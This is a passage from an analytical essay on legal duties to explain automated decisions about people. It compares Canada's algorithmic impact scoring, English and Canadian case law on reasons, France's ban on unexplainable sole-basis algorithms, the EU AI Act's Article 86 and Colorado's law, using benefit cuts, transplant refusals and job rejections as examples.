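Canada's federal government tries to avoid such edges by scoring each system. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it uses software in decisions about people. The answers place the system at one of four levels, from little or no impact at Level I to very high and irreversible impact at Level IV.

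Suppose the department that runs the federal Employment Insurance scheme wants software to stop sickness payments when medical records suggest that someone can work again. The table paraphrases part of the questionnaire and gives plausible answers.

| Matter | Answer for this system | Effect on the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the people affected | High, because they have been ill | Raises it |
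| Whether the software decides or advises | It decides | Raises it |
| Whether the algorithm is secret or hard to explain | No | Adds little |
| Effect on income | High | Raises it |
| How long the effects last | Several months | Raises it somewhat |
| Whether the effects are reversible | Probably, through back payments | Adds little |
| Use of personal data | Medical records | Raises it |

If the answers earned 55% of the risk points, the system would be at Level III (51% to 75%). Under the directive as first issued, every claimant who lost payments would receive an explanation with the decision, and a person would have to make that decision. At Level II, software could decide alone, and claimants would get an explanation only if they asked. At Level I, a general explanation of common results, posted on a website, could be enough.

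But the questionnaire also awards points for precautions, such as consulting experts and checking data quality. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may reduce its risk score by 15%. Here the score would fall from 55% to about 47%, and the system would drop to Level II. A claimant who lost $500 a week would still lose that amount, but she would now have to ask for an explanation, and the system could decide her case without a person reviewing it.

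On the cost-benefit view, precautions can justify a weaker duty to explain, because if they prevent mistakes, explanations have fewer left to catch. The argument from respect does not support this, because someone whose payments stop has the same claim to hear why, however carefully the department tested its software. It would be better to let precautions reduce duties that exist to prevent errors, such as outside review, and keep the duty to give claimants an explanation unchanged.

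Departments also score their own systems. An official who thinks of back payments will call the harm reversible, but one who thinks of a claimant's rent may not, and a few points can decide the level. Departments have to publish their completed assessments, so critics can dispute the answers. But the score describes the system rather than the person, so a claimant with savings gets the same treatment as one about to lose her home.

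Unlike the European laws, the directive has required since a 2023 revision that individual explanations include a justification of the decision along with the main factors behind it. A department that stopped sickness payments would have to argue that the medical evidence showed the claimant could work, not just report which records the software had read. However, the directive applies only to federal departments, so it does not cover people turned down by private companies.

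### Leaving it to judges

Unlike a list or a score, a judge can consider the particular person. English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but courts sometimes find that fairness requires them. In *Doody* (1993), people serving mandatory life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary had set the minimum time each would spend in prison. Judges advised him in confidence, and he could depart from their advice.

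The House of Lords decided that before the minister set how many years a prisoner must serve, the prisoner must be told the substance of the judges' advice so that he could respond to it. The minister also had to give reasons for departing from that advice. Lord Mustill, who wrote the leading opinion, thought that a prisoner could hardly make a useful case without knowing what counted against him. He also thought that without reasons a prisoner could not find out whether the minister had made an error that a court could correct. The first argument concerns what Vredenburgh calls agency, and the second concerns accountability.

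Stephen Sedley's judgment in the dental college case, a few weeks later, shows a limit on the duty to give reasons. He counted personal liberty among the interests that routinely require reasons, but not an academic rating. The college's other way to obtain reasons was to show that its rating looked aberrant, which can be hard to do without already knowing the reasons.

Judges can decide what reasons must contain as well as when they are required. In *Vavilov* (2019), Canada's Supreme Court held that where a decision has severe effects on someone, the reasons "must reflect the stakes". The Court ruled for Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. The Registrar of Citizenship had cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees, without properly addressing the argument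 that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity.

*Vavilov* also bears on whether a decision may be justified afterwards. The Court held that where reasons are due, the decision-maker's own reasons have to support the result. It is not enough that somebody could justify the decision, and a reviewing court should not replace bad reasons with better ones of its own. This is stricter than Babic and colleagues' view of later justifications, but it makes sense for a court, given how easily Zhou and Joachims found respectable grounds for random ratings. An agency that expected to rely on arguments its lawyers came up with later would also have little reason to consider the case properly first.

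When courts set the threshold, they can adapt to new software without a change in the law and treat an unusually vulnerable person differently. But they work slowly and mostly help people who can sue. A claimant may have to win a case to find out that she was entitled to reasons. Agencies also have to guess what a court will require, and one that decides 50,000 claims a year can't wait for a ruling on each. English courts apply these duties to give reasons to public bodies, so a private employer can usually ignore them.

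### Forbidding what nobody can explain

France restricts which algorithms public authorities may use as the sole basis for a decision. In June 2018, its Constitutional Council upheld a law that let authorities base individual decisions entirely on algorithms. But it held that whoever is responsible for an algorithm must control it and how it develops, well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form she can understand, how it was applied to her. Authorities may not base a decision solely on software that can revise its own rules without the control and approval of the person responsible for it, or on an algorithm whose principles they can't reveal without disclosing protected secrets.

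South Korea's law and the French ruling differ in who bears the consequences when a model can't be explained. South Korea's law requires explanations only as far as is technically feasible, so if a benefits office buys a model that nobody can explain, the claimant gets a poorer answer. The French ruling bars the office from letting such a model decide alone. This gives agencies a reason to ask about explanations before they sign a contract, when they can still choose another system.

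London's objection applies here, since a ban could deprive people of more accurate decisions. The objection is weaker for benefits than for medicine, because the law should already set the criteria for a benefit. The larger problem is that the ban covers only software that decides alone. An office could keep the opaque model and have an official approve each result, but the official might rely on the model completely, and the claimant would be no better informed. A ban would be harder to evade if it also applied whenever officials drew strongly on the output, which is the test in *SCHUFA*.

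### Three decisions compared

The table shows how the rules apply to three decisions that software makes without human review: a cut in someone's benefits, a refusal to offer a patient an organ, and a private employer's rejection of a job applicant. Each column assumes that the person lives where the rule applies. The entries for Article 86 show only whether the use is on the list, and ignore the delays and the overlap with the GDPR.

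| Rule | Benefit cut | Transplant refusal | Rejected job application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect: GDPR | Explanation on request | Explanation on request | Explanation on request |
| List: AI Act, Article 86 | Listed | Not clearly listed | Listed |
| List: Colorado, from 2027 | Notice within 30 days | Probably notice within 30 days | Notice within 30 days |
| List: US credit law | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
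| Score: Canada's directive | Explanation if the benefit is federal, with timing set by the level | Nothing, because provinces run health care | Nothing |
| Judges: English common law | Reasons likely | Uncertain | Nothing |
| Ban: France | No fully automated cut unless the agency can explain it | The same, if a public body decides | Nothing |

The person whose benefits are cut gets the most consistent protection, which fits the view that power over people who can't opt out needs justifying. The job applicant is protected only by laws that cover private companies. The transplant patient has the most to lose, yet two of the seven rules give her no protection and two more leave her position unclear. This is largely an accident of how legislatures divide up their work, and nobody seems to have decided that patients deserve fewer reasons than benefit claimants.

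If an employee instead glances at each result and approves it, the French ban no longer applies. Under the GDPR, the answer depends on how much the employee relied on the software. Article 86 and Colorado's law still apply, because they cover software that contributes to a decision. English judges would ask much the same questions as before. A rule that covers any real influence by the software is therefore harder to evade than one that requires full automation.

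All the general rules take stakes into account in some form, and Canada's questionnaire also covers whether harm can be undone, in line with the cost-benefit view. None of them bases the threshold for individual explanations on how often a system is wrong. They account for power only roughly, by treating public bodies differently or by listing important goods. Under Article 86, for example, an applicant for a Saturday job at one of 40 local cafés has the same rights as an applicant to the only large employer in town.

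### Scarcity and war

None of these thresholds depends on whether a good is scarce. The lists still cover many decisions about scarce goods, because jobs and health care are often scarce, but the explanations the laws require suit plentiful goods better. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company may be able to satisfy the law by telling a customer what change in her data would have altered the result. A liver patient with a score of 61 might learn that she needed 64, but the next week, with different patients and a different donor, 58 might be enough. The figure would be accurate but of little use to her unless the hospital also explained how it compares patients and why.

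In 1995, a health authority in Cambridge refused to pay for further treatment for a ten-year-old girl with leukaemia, partly because the treatment was unlikely to work and would be expensive. An English judge, John Laws, held that when a child's life was at stake the authority had to "do more than toll the bell of tight resources" and explain the priorities that had led it to refuse. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision the same day. The court thought it was unrealistic to expect an authority to prove in court why its money would do more good elsewhere.

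The appeal judges had a point that courts are poorly suited to running a hospital budget, but they could have required the authority to state its priorities without deciding whether those priorities were right. Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition requires little more than that. Instead, the judges treated scarcity as a reason to require less justification, whereas Babic and colleagues think it calls for more.

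Legislatures have deliberately left out military decisions. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's law exempts systems used only for defence or national security. Canada's directive, as first issued, excluded national security systems. The duties that apply to the same software can therefore depend on who uses it. If police used a listed program to assess whether a man was dangerous, he might eventually have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, although national law could restrict it. If soldiers used it to detain him in a war, he would have to rely on a detainee's right to reasons under the law of armed conflict.
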